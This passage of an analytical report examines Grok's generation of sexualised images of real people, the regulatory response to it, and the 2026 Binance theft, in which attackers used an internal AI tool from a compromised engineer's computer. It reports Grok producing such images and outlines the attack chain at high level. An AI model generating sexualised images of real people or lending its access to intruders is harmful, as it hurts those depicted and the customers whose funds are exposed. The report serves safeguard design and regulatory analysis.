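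According to Computer Weekly, the research group AI Forensics studied 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. It found that 53% of the images contained people in "minimal attire", and that 81% of these people appeared to be women. That category includes legal pictures, so the study is better evidence of how common such images were than of how many were illegal.

Here, the users' purpose was clear from both the request and the finished image. Software can't determine from a photo whether the person in it has consented, but it doesn't need to if the provider refuses to sexualise any photo of a real person. This rule would wrongly refuse a few users editing pictures of themselves, but that is minor compared with the harm it would prevent.

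The failure was therefore in the provider's own check on prompts and images. Vergnolle concludes that Grok's guardrails "were removed, or never built", for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. The supporting evidence includes accusations in lawsuits and a report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

X had also missed an earlier opportunity to find the problem. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. According to Vergnolle, none of X's three annual reports had assessed Grok, and one had classified the spread of child abuse material as a low risk.

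The UK's online safety regulator, Ofcom (2026), opened an investigation on 12 January and reported three days later that X said it had introduced measures to stop the Grok account from creating intimate images of people. In June, International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that still found explicit AI-generated images on Grok's platform. This is evidence of poor image removal, but it doesn't prove that the January measures failed, because hosting an image is different from generating a new one.

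According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026), the case was still open on 14 October. Ofcom had narrowed it to X's duties on illegal content. It set aside the part about protecting children from pornography after X fixed a fault in its age checks that was not directly related to the reports about Grok. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, it can ask a court to order internet providers to block a service.

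These powers depend partly on whether a company offers its chatbot as a separate app or as part of a social network. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* reports Ofcom's warning that current UK law restricts action against standalone chatbots. The same image generator could therefore face less regulation as a separate app. CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes* reports that the UK's data-protection regulator has opened its own investigation. The European Commission is also investigating X under the Digital Services Act.

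Vergnolle questions whether the EU needed its new ban rather than firmer enforcement of existing law. The UK case supports the concern about enforcement, since Ofcom had reached no finding after nine months. But the Digital Services Act relies heavily on a platform's assessment of its own risks, and X left Grok out of that assessment. The ban lets a regulator ask directly whether the image generator has adequate safeguards.

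### The AI tool in the Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI attributed the theft to a North Korean group, which North Korea denies. Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, summarises the company's own report on what happened:

| Date | What the attackers did | Could a check on the AI tool have covered it? |
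|---|---|---|
| June | Infected an engineer's computer through a tampered developer tool, and learned who worked on Binance's wallets | No |
| September | Posed as an employer and got a second engineer to download a coding test that contained malware | No |
| 20 October | Used that engineer's computer and an internal AI tool to take control of two wallet developers' systems | Yes |
| 29 October | Used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that signs wallet transactions | No |

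Binance noticed the June infection, replaced the computer and reset the engineer's credentials, but the attackers kept what they had learned about colleagues. On 29 October they took 233.46 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP within four minutes, then moved on to bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies.

On 20 October, the requests to the AI tool came from a real employee's computer. A check only of whether the user worked at Binance would probably have let them through, just as a provider's verification lets through a stolen account. A narrower limit might have helped, such as a rule that one engineer can't use the tool to reach another engineer's machine. Neither Constantin nor the security executive Ori Segal explains exactly how the tool helped the attackers, so it isn't clear from their accounts whether such a rule would have worked.

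Segal argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the tool was the only new element. The other steps needed no model and relied on familiar weaknesses, including reused credentials and an overly broad deployment permission. Segal's company sells security software, but the table supports this view, since only one of its four steps involved AI.

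The last failure was at the signing service. The attackers' script went directly to it, so even perfect rules on the AI tool would not have applied to the withdrawals. The signing service handles every transaction, whether an employee, an agent or a thief requests it. A cap on hourly withdrawals, or a second person's approval above a certain amount, would have worked there the way the shop's refund total works inside the refund tool. Any limits Binance had in place did not stop the attackers from emptying five wallets of XRP in four minutes.

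Binance apologised and promised to cover all customer losses. By 3 November, around $2.85 billion of the stolen assets had been frozen or intercepted. Cabral (2026) reports in *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* that the company rebuilt systems and withdrew the affected engineers' credentials.

Abu Dhabi's financial regulator, Binance's main regulator, opened a formal review of the exchange in December, according to The News International's *Binance faces top regulator review over governance after $6.3B heist* (2026). The review covers Binance's governance, its outsourcing and how it stores customers' assets, including how much it keeps in wallets connected to the internet.
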